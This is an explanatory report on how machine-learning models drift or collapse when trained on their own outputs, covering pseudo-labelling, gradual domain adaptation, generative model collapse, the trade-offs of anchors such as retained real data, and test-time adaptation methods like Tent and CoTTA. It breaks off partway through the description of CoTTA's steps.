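# Preventing drift when AI systems train on their own outputs: anchors and the trade-off between stability and adaptation

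## How a model that learns from its own outputs drifts, and what an anchor does

Self-training means updating a machine-learning model on outputs, labels or scores that the model or a recent copy of it produced. Developers use it with image classifiers, image generators, language models and software agents built on language models. It saves much of the cost of human labels, but mistakes in the model's output can enter its training data, and the next version may then make them more often.

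Drift is the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from a stated reference over successive updates. An anchor is a component that developers hold fixed, or let change only slowly, to limit how far those updates can move the model. A stock of real data can serve as an anchor, as can a copy of the model's original weights, the numbers that training adjusts to change what the model computes. Developers sometimes want drift, such as when the world has changed and the model should adapt, and an anchor can limit that drift too.

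### The loop

Self-training repeats four steps.

1. The model produces outputs, such as class predictions for unlabelled photographs or written answers to a set of questions.
2. A rule selects some of these outputs, or attaches labels or scores to them. A common rule for classifiers keeps only the predictions with the highest confidence.
3. Training updates the weights so that the model reproduces the selected outputs more reliably.
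4. The updated model produces the next round of outputs.

A pseudo-label is a label that the model produces and training then treats as correct. Nothing in the basic training loop checks it against the truth. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses "confirmation bias" to describe the result of a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. The remedy it tests is a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every training batch. In the experiments of *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022), pseudo-label accuracy fell quickly and non-linearly as the number of human labels shrank. Wrong pseudo-labels were usually most common early in training, when the model had learned least.

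People accept this risk because the alternatives are often worse. Sensors age, road conditions change, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads can shift within a day. Collecting new labels each time is impractical, while unlabelled data arrive without extra effort. Leaving the model unchanged is also risky, because its accuracy can fall as new data become less like the data it was trained on.

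### Drift, error accumulation, collapse and forgetting

Suppose a classifier sorts garden-camera photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. Its owner trained it on daytime photographs that people had labelled. The night-time photographs have no labels, so each week the owner has the classifier label the new ones and then retrains it on those labels.

The owner keeps a fixed set of photographs to measure drift. Each week, they compare the classifier's predictions on this set with those of the source model, which is the model before self-training began. If the disagreement grows from week to week, the classifier is drifting. This may be an improvement, for example if the classifier has learned to recognize foxes in the dark.

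Error accumulation is the harmful kind of drift, in which mistakes in one round's labels cause more mistakes in the next. In the first week, the classifier labels 10 of 100 foxes as dogs. Training on those labels makes it more likely to label foxes as dogs, so it mislabels 15 the following week and 24 the week after. Collapse is a severe loss of accuracy or variety under self-training. Here, the collapsed classifier would label every animal a dog. Accuracy alone can hide this, because the classifier would still score 90% if nine in ten visitors to the garden were dogs.

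Forgetting can happen even when every label is correct. The classifier might learn from night-time photographs that a person had labelled correctly, become excellent at them, and start to fail on the daytime ones it used to get right. Better labels would therefore fix error accumulation but might not prevent forgetting.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) defines representational drift, a term neuroscientists use, as a lasting change in how a network represents a task internally while its performance on that task stays the same. If performance changes too, the paper calls the change learning or forgetting. This report uses "drift" more broadly, to include changes in behaviour.

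### Adapting through the years

Whether the loop helps or harms depends a good deal on how far the data move between rounds. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) tested this by classifying gender in photographs of American high-school seniors. Their labelled source data were the first 2,000 images, from 1905 to 1935. The target was 2,000 images from 1969 to 1973, and 14,000 unlabelled images covered the years between.

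A small convolutional network reached 98% accuracy on held-out photographs from the source years but only 75% on the later ones. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised that to 77%. Gradual self-training, which worked through the photographs in chronological order, raised it to 84%. The source model labelled the next group of photographs in time, and a new model trained on those labels then labelled the group after it. Each step dropped the 10% of images with the least confident predictions.

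The same comparison on handwritten digits used source images rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and target images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The figures are means over five runs.

| Method | Portraits, accuracy on target years | Rotated digits, accuracy on target angles |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images pooled | 78.9% | 38.0% |
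| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

In the pooled row, the model trains on the same unlabelled images as in gradual self-training but loses most of the benefit, so most of the gain comes from the order in which the model sees the images, not from the extra data.

A model can learn from its own guesses because the positions of the unlabelled points give it new information. For example, a classifier's boundary might run midway between two clouds of points. If both clouds move by less than their distance to the boundary, every point is still on the correct side, so every pseudo-label is right, but the boundary may no longer be in the middle. Training a new classifier on those labels to keep as much distance as possible from both clouds moves the boundary back to the middle, so it can handle another small shift. If the clouds move too far in one step, some or all of the points end up on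 the wrong side of the old boundary, and the model trains on false labels.

Small steps are therefore essential, and the individual images must change gradually, not just the overall mixture. Kumar and colleagues built a second sequence of digit sets by mixing a growing share of fully rotated images in with upright ones. The mixture changed slowly, but each rotated image was still some 55 degrees away from anything the source model had been trained on. Accuracy was 33.5%, no better than with direct self-training.

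Self-training also needs something that makes the model change, because a model already fits the labels it produces. In these experiments, the change came from hard labels (a flat yes or no in place of a probability) and from regularisation, the restrictions that keep a model from fitting its training data too exactly. In a separate comparison on the portraits, gradual self-training reached 82.6% with both, 80.1% with soft labels and 76.5% without regularisation. The last figure is barely above that of the unadapted model, which shows that self-training can fail by changing the model too little as well as by making it drift.

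Some newer methods that use gradual self-training as a baseline add an explicit anchor. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep fixed copies of the source model's encoder (the part that turns an image into a list of numbers) and its classifier. As adaptation proceeds, their method shifts the encoded source images towards the current data and penalises any shift that stops the fixed classifier from giving the true source labels. They report 87.6% on the portraits, against 82.6% for gradual self-training. Their baseline matches the lower of the two results in the 2020 paper, and the margin over the higher result is just under 4 points instead of 5. The 87.6% is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the anchor contributed.

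### How fast errors can grow

Adding steps makes each shift smaller but also adds rounds of labels that nobody has checked. Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on how much the loss can grow for linear classifiers. If no point moves further than ρ in one step, and the classifier tries to keep a margin of 1/R between its boundary and the data, then one round of self-training multiplies the loss by at most 2/(1 − ρR), plus terms for limited data and for the best loss any classifier could reach. That factor is never below 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. Even if it only doubles at each step, a bound that starts at 2% passes 100% after six steps. They also constructed a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

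When the data do not shift, their bound grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. But following the data then has no benefit, and they give a case in which one round on unchanged data doubles the loss, which would have stayed the same if the classifier had been left alone.

Exponential growth is far gloomier than what happens in practice, where a fairly large number of steps often helps. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a different bound on the final error:

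ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε₀ is the source model's error, T the number of steps, Δ the average distance between one stage's data and the next, and n the number of unlabelled examples per stage. (O and Õ hide constants and slowly growing factors.) The product TΔ is the length of the path from source to target. The term T/√n grows with each added round of fitting guesses to a finite sample, while the last term shrinks because more stages bring more data. An intermediate number of steps is therefore best, as He and colleagues also found in their experiments.

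The 2023 bound is much tighter than the 2020 one for long sequences, but not in every case. If the starting classifier is perfect, the classes stay cleanly separable and data is unlimited, the 2020 analysis gives zero error at every step, while the 2023 bound still adds error for the distance travelled.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Before self-training on this scale, Stephen Grossberg, who works on mathematical models of the brain, had already named the conflict between following new data and keeping old knowledge. He called it the stability-plasticity dilemma in 1980, according to *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013). Stability means keeping existing abilities and behaviour, and plasticity is the ability to change in response to new data or tasks. According to *Adaptive Resonance Theory* (Carpenter and Grossberg, 1986), a recognition system must be plastic enough to learn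 about significant new events but remain stable when it encounters irrelevant or often repeated ones.

Their network deals with the dilemma by checking each input before learning from it. One subsystem compares the input with the pattern it has learned for a familiar category. If the match is good, learning refines that category. If it is poor, a second subsystem interrupts, and the network searches for a better category or starts a new one, which protects the old category from an input that doesn't belong to it. A single setting, called vigilance, controls how fine the categories are. Carpenter and Grossberg argued that without the second subsystem, the first would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it recoded the old ones endlessly.

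Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe a continuum from catastrophic forgetting at the plastic end to entrenchment at the stable end. Catastrophic forgetting, reported by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990, is the complete loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. In entrenchment, whatever the network learned first is hard to change. They moved a simulated network along this continuum by changing one number in the training rule. In standard training, the correction to a unit's weights shrinks almost to zero once its output is close to 0 or 1, even when that output is wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope used in the correction kept the weights adjustable and removed the advantage of early-learned items. The advantage returned when the constant was zero. An earlier study had found that the advantage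 survived such a change, so the size of the effect may depend on the training set.

More stability isn't always better, even in brains. Grossberg points out that the motor settings that suited an infant's body would be a nuisance in an adult, so forgetting them is useful.

### What can be held fixed

Developers can attach an anchor at several points in the loop.

- The training data. Each round includes real or human-labelled examples alongside the model's own outputs.
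- The weights. Developers freeze part of the network, penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or return the model to earlier weights, which is one kind of reset.
- The outputs. The weights may move, but training penalises answers that depart from those of an earlier model. In reinforcement learning for language models, this usually takes the form of a KL penalty, a cost proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
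- The relations between features. Features are the numbers with which a network describes an image or a patch of one. Training can preserve which patches resemble which, and leave the numbers themselves free to change.
- The source of the labels. A separate model, the teacher, supplies the targets, and the student is the model that learns to match them. A frozen teacher never changes. The weights of an averaged teacher are a running average of the student's, so it follows the student with a delay.
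- The test for accepting an update. The model or agent may change in any way, but the new version replaces the old one only if it passes a check that the update cannot alter.

The choice of anchor affects how much a model can still learn. In their review of continual learning, van der Veldt and colleagues observe that freezing components or penalising weight changes directly opposes internal change, while replaying old data or constraining outputs can keep performance steady as the internals reorganise. They also discuss resets as a way to restore the ability to learn new tasks, which networks gradually lose when they train on many tasks in sequence. These resets pull the weights back towards random starting values. Pulling them towards the trained source model would take nearly the same code, but it would protect what that model knows, favouring stability over adaptation.

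An anchor that moves can also preserve a mistake. *CLS* (2022), a paper on two networks that label data for each other, warns that an averaged teacher and its student are so closely coupled that errors may build up between them. Once the teacher has learned a misclassification, training the student to match the teacher can make the error irreversible.

### A toy model of the trade

How strong should an anchor be? The following model is an illustration made for this text, with no experiment behind its numbers. It reduces a model's behaviour to a position x on a line. The anchor sits at 0, where self-training starts, and the best position is D. Each round moves the model as follows:

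x(t+1) = x(t) + g(D − x(t)) − a·x(t) + noise

The number g is the amount of correct information in the self-made labels. This information pulls the model towards D, while the anchor pulls it back towards 0 with strength a. The noise, which has mean zero and standard deviation s, represents random labelling mistakes.

After many rounds the average position settles at gD/(g + a), which falls short of D by aD/(g + a). Around that average the noise keeps the model jittering. As long as g + a lies between 0 and 2, the long-run squared error is the sum of the two effects:

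(aD/(g + a))² + s²/((g + a)(2 − g − a))

A stronger anchor increases the first term and, over the range that matters here, reduces the second. With g = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the results are:

| Policy | Best position near (D = 0.5) | Best position far (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Never update the model | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Self-train with no anchor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Self-train with an anchor of a = 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.13 |

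In the near case, the anchor beats both the free loop and the untouched model, and 0.02 is close to the best strength. In the far case, the same anchor gives more than four times the error of the free loop, though it is still much better than never updating. The break-even point is about D = 0.71. For D = 2, the best anchor is about thirty times weaker, at about 0.0006, and is less than 2% better than using no anchor. D and g are hard to measure without labels, and people self-train because labels are scarce.

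If g = 0, the labels contain no correct information and only noise moves the model. Without an anchor, the variance of its position then grows by 0.01 per step without limit. An anchor of strength 0.02 holds the variance at about 0.25, but the model fluctuates around the anchor point and never approaches D.

Error accumulation corresponds to a negative g, meaning that the labels push the model away from the best position. An anchor weaker than that push can't stop the model from drifting indefinitely, and a slightly stronger one only limits how far it drifts. With g = −0.01, a = 0.02 and D = 0.5, the model settles on average at −0.5, farther from the best position than where it started.

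## Generative models retrained on their own samples

A generative model learns from examples, such as sentences or pictures of faces, to produce new ones like them. When each version trains only on samples from the version before, it gets no new information about the world, and the model drifts at random, as in the toy model with g = 0. A bell curve, the simplest generative model, shows how quickly this does damage.

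### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is fully described by its mean and its variance, which measures how widely the values spread. Each round of retraining draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, meaning with the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The next round discards those numbers and draws n more from the new curve.

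The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the n numbers from their own mean. Any sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this average comes out slightly too small. The expected variance after t generations is

(1 − 1/n)^t × the original variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. A few unusually wide curves raise that average, and in the typical run only about 13% is left. The mean also wanders, and after 100 generations it is typically off by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The expected squared error of the mean equals the average variance lost. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that this also holds for loops that keep their older data.

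Statisticians usually correct the estimate by multiplying it by n/(n − 1). The expected variance then stays constant, but the curve still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, a fall by half followed by a rise by half leaves 75% of the original variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that, even with the corrected estimates, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

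Rare items disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words, and a model generates 10,000 words to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that the word never appears, in which case a successor that fits the sample exactly can never produce it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They identify finite samples as the main cause, but collapse can also occur because the model can't represent the data's true distribution or because training doesn't find the best fit.

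"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", published in *Nature*, reports an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The first generation was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, and each later generation was trained on the previous one's continuations of each block of the training text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 20 to 28 points from the first fine-tuned model's score of 34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the degradation was minor.

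### Replacing old data or keeping it

A loop can also keep the original real data and the samples from every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this "accumulate" arrangement with "replace", in which each generation's samples replace all earlier data.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. Each generation produces n labelled points, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². The average squared test error of the model at generation t, measured against the true relationship, is

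Replace: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × t

Accumulate: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The formula for replacement comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. Each generation adds noise to its labels, and under replacement all of it carries over to the next model, so the error grows linearly. Under accumulation, generation i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise has weight 1/i and contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these fractions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

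An accumulated set is also larger, which alone could explain the advantage. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third arrangement, in which the training set grows just as fast but contains only samples from the latest model. The error in this arrangement still grows without limit, though only logarithmically. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
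|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In this setting, accumulation limits the damage from self-training, but no later model beats the first, so a developer would do even better to stop after generation 1.

The language experiments gave a more encouraging result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each generation produced a new collection of the same size. The figures below are cross-entropy losses on held-out stories, where lower is better.

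| Model (parameters) | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2 (125 million) | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

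With the growing synthetic set, the 9-million-parameter GPT-2 reached 2.18 at generation 4, so the extra synthetic data only partly made up for the missing real data. The second row shows results at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words. This removes rare wording from the samples the next generation trains on, and replacement then does far more harm.

Accumulation improved on the first model here, although the regression formula rules that out. One likely reason is extra training, since the models made a single pass through their data and a larger dataset meant more updates. When the same GPT-2 trained on a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 with one pass and by only 0.12 with three. The "real" stories that served as the anchor had themselves been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

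Image models did worse. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, which compress images into short codes and generate new images from random codes, on about 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the models ended up generating essentially one face. Accumulation slowed the rise in test error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. The model could still reconstruct glasses in a real photograph, so it hadn't completely lost the ability to depict them. A third experiment, on molecular shapes, ran for eight generations. Test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation, while under replacement most of the damage came with the first synthetic generation.

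Whether any of this counts as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on conflicting uses of the term, shows that in the regression example above, replacement collapses if collapse means unbounded error, but not if it means vanishing variance. Accumulation avoids collapse under both definitions but not under another. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), *Position* identified eight definitions in all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without bound, so a model can avoid collapse in their sense and still stop drawing glasses.

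### How much weight the real data need

Instead of keeping every old sample, developers can mix a set proportion of real data into each round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at round t as

(1 − λ) × real data + λ × samples from the current model

where λ, the synthetic share, may change from round to round. At λ = 1 the loop has no anchor. For smaller values, they report two conditions for stability that Bertrand and colleagues established in 2024: the first model must already be close to the real data, and the real share must be large enough in every round. The first condition matters because the proof is local. It guarantees that a good model stays near the data, and promises nothing about a poor one finding its way there.

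For language models, the review suggests capping the synthetic share of training data at 60% to 90% for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for models that follow instructions, and 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These limits reflect how harmful mistakes would be, and none of the formulas in this area yields them. Xie and Hu also write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% cap unless they use "collapse" in two senses. Their practical advice is easier to defend, and it is to start with a low λ, avoid sampling settings that cut off rare outputs, monitor the variety of the output, and return to an earlier version if that variety falls.

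He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, found an exact answer for a different loop, in which n new real examples arrive every round. The latest model adds m samples of its own, and the developer discards everything older. For a Gaussian, the new estimate of the mean is w times the average of the real examples plus (1 − w) times the average of the synthetic ones. Writing k for n/m, the long-run squared error, relative to using only the current real examples, is

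(w² + (1 − w)²k) / (2w − w²)

The weight that minimises this is w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2, and the relative error at that weight equals w. With equal numbers of real and synthetic examples, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and the error is 38% lower than without synthetic data.

Synthetic data helps here, unlike in the regression example, because the previous model was trained on real examples that the developer no longer has, and its samples carry some of that information. In the regression example, every synthetic sample came from one fixed batch of real data and could contain no more information than that batch. He, Xu and Cheng show that the synthetic term works like a penalty for moving away from the previous model, so this loop has two anchors. The new real data limit cumulative error, and the old model limits how far one noisy batch can move the estimate.

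Many developers would simply pool the two kinds of data and count every example equally. The formula gives the price of doing so:

| Synthetic examples per real one | Best weight on real data | Relative error at best weight | Relative error when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Pooling real and synthetic examples raises the error only slightly when there are equal numbers of each. With a hundred synthetic examples for every real one, pooling gives about five times the lowest achievable error, because the few real examples get far too little weight.

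When the variance is also estimated, the error of that estimate grows to infinity if w is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is about 1% for m = 100. Pooling keeps w above this threshold when a round has at least two examples of each kind, so in this model it wastes information but doesn't cause collapse.

Choosing a weight requires knowing which examples are real. He, Xu and Cheng point to watermarks and statistical detectors, but reliable detection is still an open problem, so Turgeman and Tirer studied a training loop that doesn't need it. Each batch mixes real and synthetic samples in unknown order, and the developer keeps every batch and trains the model on all of them without distinguishing real from synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer considered the real fraction of each new batch multiplied by that batch's share of all data accumulated by that round. They proved that the estimates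 converge to the true values if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds is infinite.

Any fixed fraction of real data above zero satisfies this condition, even 1%. With batches of constant size, the fraction can also shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A fraction that shrinks like 1/log t is slow enough, but 1/√t is too fast, and the estimates then converge to the wrong values.

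However, convergence can be very slow. As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimated mean improves at the best possible rate, and doubling the number of rounds halves its squared error. With 90% synthetic batches, Turgeman and Tirer's update rule implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds. They conclude that detecting and removing synthetic data is still worthwhile in practice, even though the loop would eventually recover without it.

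### The same random numbers every generation

All of these results assume that each generation's samples are fresh random draws. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that a common piece of software can break that assumption, producing what looks just like rapid collapse.

Many researchers use the software vLLM to generate text from language models. To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random positive number for every entry in the vocabulary, divides each entry's probability by its number, and outputs the entry with the largest result. Researchers often fix a seed, the starting value of the random number generator, to make an experiment repeatable. When they submit a batch of prompts with one seeded configuration, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every prompt at each position in the generated text. It uses those numbers again if the researchers keep the same seed for the next generation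 of the model.

Suppose a word has a probability of 5% and its random draw is 0.02, where the average draw is 1. In Liu and Han's simplified model, the word would appear at that position in about 68% of the texts instead of 5%. Training on those texts makes the word more probable. If its probability rises to 30%, the same draw puts it there in about 95% of the next batch. Repeating the draw favours the same word every time, so the effect doesn't average out as it would with new draws.

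The experiment used eight published models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter selected 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original weights trained on them. No real text was retained for training apart from the short prompts. Liu and Han measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences in 800 continuations that were distinct. On two models they tried every combination of sharing the random numbers across a batch and repeating them across generations:

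| Seeds | Shared within a batch | Repeated each generation | StableLM-2-1.6B, start → generation 3 | StableLM-3B, start → generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A fixed seed for each prompt | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| Independent seeds | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

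Variety collapsed only when the random seeds were both shared and repeated across generations. In that condition, seven of the eight models fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by generation 3. When only the seeds were changed, to independent ones, all seven stayed at 0.98 or above. Using a new shared seed in each generation was not completely safe. In two of three such runs that continued to generation 8, a single phrase spread to 15% and 30% of the texts.

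Liu and Han generated text with the third-generation weights of the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B, using independent seeds. Variety recovered to 0.82, but 46% of the new texts still began with the phrase that had filled every earlier one. Part of the drift was therefore in the weights, and correcting the seeds late in a loop doesn't remove it.

Even with independent seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly. By generation 3, the perplexity of their texts, measured by a separate language model, had risen by about 33% to 100%, and the texts had grown longer. For StableLM-2-1.6B, perplexity rose from 94 to 145 and then levelled off, reaching 147 at generation 5. This pattern is compatible with the gradual build-up of error in the theory. However, each generation in these runs restarted from the original weights, which is itself an anchor. One run of StableLM-2-1.6B carried its weights forward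 instead and gave much the same result over five generations.

The other three models lost coherence within three generations, even with independent seeds. Granite-3.3-2B produced word salad in the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation in the third, when 93% of its texts contained a long run of symbols. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B moved more slowly towards lists of words and sudden changes of language. The variety score did not detect the loss of coherence because the nonsense texts all differed from one another, and Granite still scored 0.996. Liu and Han did not test whether a different training recipe or different prompts would have prevented the loss of coherence.

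Earlier demonstrations that shared and repeated a seed may therefore have measured the effects of the sampler as well as self-training, so their speed of collapse is not a reliable guide to what would happen in a loop with independent draws. Liu and Han examined one peer-reviewed pipeline, by Kazdan and colleagues (2025), which sampled from the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. The pipeline's script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded configuration. In the released data for one iteration, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. This shows that the problem occurs in published work, but not how much of that paper's reported behaviour it caused. Liu and Han did not check which other fast collapses had reused a seed.

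Repeated seeds probably don't explain the 2024 *Nature* result. Its text came from beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and makes no random draws that a seed could repeat. Beam search also discards rare wording, which could itself speed up collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did generate their stories with vLLM, so their seeds are worth checking. But the advantage of accumulation also appears in the regression proof and in the experiments with faces and molecules. Their worst result, at temperature 0.3, also doesn't fit the seed explanation well, because repeated seeds did no more harm than independent ones in Liu and Han's tests at temperature 0.7.

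Most of the chains in the seed experiment ran only once, with models that are small by current standards. But the contrast is large, and it held for three models when Liu and Han repeated the experiment with another starting seed. Giving each request its own seed is also an easy remedy.

### Does anyone really replace all the data?

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that, in practice, new data is added to old data rather than replacing it. Text accumulates on the web, and training sets have grown with it, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. The researchers consider even their own accumulation scenario pessimistic, because it adds unfiltered model output and no new human text.

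Shumailov and colleagues present their feedback loop as a model of what happens on the internet as model output becomes pervasive. They warn about developers who scrape the web indiscriminately, and they treat continued access to the original data as something people have to secure. Privacy law is one practical reason that access might be lost. He, Xu and Cheng cite California's, which lets users ask a platform to keep their personal information only for a limited time.

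For models trained on the open web, accumulation is more plausible than replacement. Old text remains when new text appears, and people keep writing, so Turgeman and Tirer's mixed loop is more realistic than either pure loop. Replacement better describes a narrower practice, in which a company fine-tunes each version of a model mainly on the previous version's answers, and results from one setting are weak evidence about the other.

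Researchers also disagree about whether real data prevent collapse or only postpone it. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from experiments with generated faces that a fixed real dataset "only delays the inevitable degradation". Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same curves showed the error levelling off at a fairly low value. The regression proof supports their interpretation, but it covers only linear models, and the face generators they trained themselves were still slowly getting worse when the experiment ended.

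### What retained data cannot supply

Even when the original data are kept, their share of the training set shrinks as synthetic data accumulate. If every generation adds a batch the same size as the original data, the real data make up 10% of the tenth model's training set and 1% of the hundredth's. The share can fall much faster if the batches are larger. Martínez and colleagues, in one of the few experiments where accumulation failed, added twice as much synthetic data as the entire existing set in each round. At that rate, only one image in 243 is real after five rounds.

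Retained data also go out of date. A text collection that closed in 2022 contains nothing about 2026, and no weighting scheme can add the missing information. The theories above assume that the true distribution never changes. If the true mean instead moved by one unit every round, the estimate under He, Xu and Cheng's update rule would trail it by (1 − w)/w units. At the best weight for equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the lag is 0.6 units. It rises to 2.7 units at the best weight for ten synthetic examples per real one, and to 9.5 at the best weight for a hundred. The weights that best suppress noise when the distribution is fixed therefore make the model slow to follow changes. If the loop has only its original real data, the estimate falls behind by the full distance the true mean has moved.

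New real data would solve this, but they are becoming harder to identify. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that developers who gathered their text before language models were widely used may have a lasting advantage. That text is the easiest to certify as human, but it is also the first part of the training set to go out of date.

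## Image classifiers that adapt from their own predictions: averaged and frozen teachers

A deployed image classifier constantly receives new real data in the photographs it classifies, but nobody labels them. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier on these photographs as they arrive. For each batch, the classifier predicts the classes of the images, then takes a small training step based on its own predictions. The original training data are usually unavailable by then, often for privacy or legal reasons, so developers can't mix labelled examples into each round.

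The standard test is ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It contains 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet's validation set, one for each of 15 types of corruption (such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression) at each of five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on clean ImageNet photographs, classifies only 18.0% of the images correctly at the highest severity. To test continual adaptation, researchers join the 15 corruptions at that severity into one stream and score each prediction when the model makes it.

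Much of the lost accuracy can be recovered without any learning. ResNet-50 contains batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network by their mean and variance. The network normally uses means and variances recorded during training, which no longer fit when the images are corrupted. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) report in *RDumb* that recomputing them from each batch of test images raises accuracy to 31.5%. Errors can't accumulate because no weights change. A method that does learn risks accumulating errors, so it has to beat this baseline to be worth using.

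### Tent and CoTTA

Tent, a method from 2021, adds learning. It treats each batch as follows:

1. The network predicts class probabilities, using freshly computed means and variances.
2. Tent calculates the entropy of each prediction. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class, and highest when the probability is spread evenly.
3. One training step lowers the entropy by adjusting only the scale and shift settings of the batch-normalisation layers.
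4. The adjusted network handles the next batch.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* that reducing the entropy of a network's predictions amounts to using those predictions as pseudo-labels. If the network gives a photograph a 60% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a fox, the training step moves it towards dog, even if the animal is a fox. A network that labels every image a dog with complete confidence also has zero entropy, so nothing in the objective prevents the network from collapsing to a single label.

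Wang and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR100-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to small pictures in 100 classes. On the first corruption, Tent's error was 37.2%, five points lower than with recomputed means and variances alone. By the fifteenth, Tent's error had grown to 90.4%, compared with 41.2% for recomputed means and variances alone.

Their own method, CoTTA, takes its labels from an averaged teacher. The teacher and the student both start as copies of the source model, and each batch goes through four steps:

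1. The teacher predicts class probabilities. If the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of that image.
2. One training step moves all the student's weights towards reproducing those probabilities.
3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
4. A small random selection of the student's weights returns to the source values. The share was 1% in the original experiments and 0.1% in the later tests described below.

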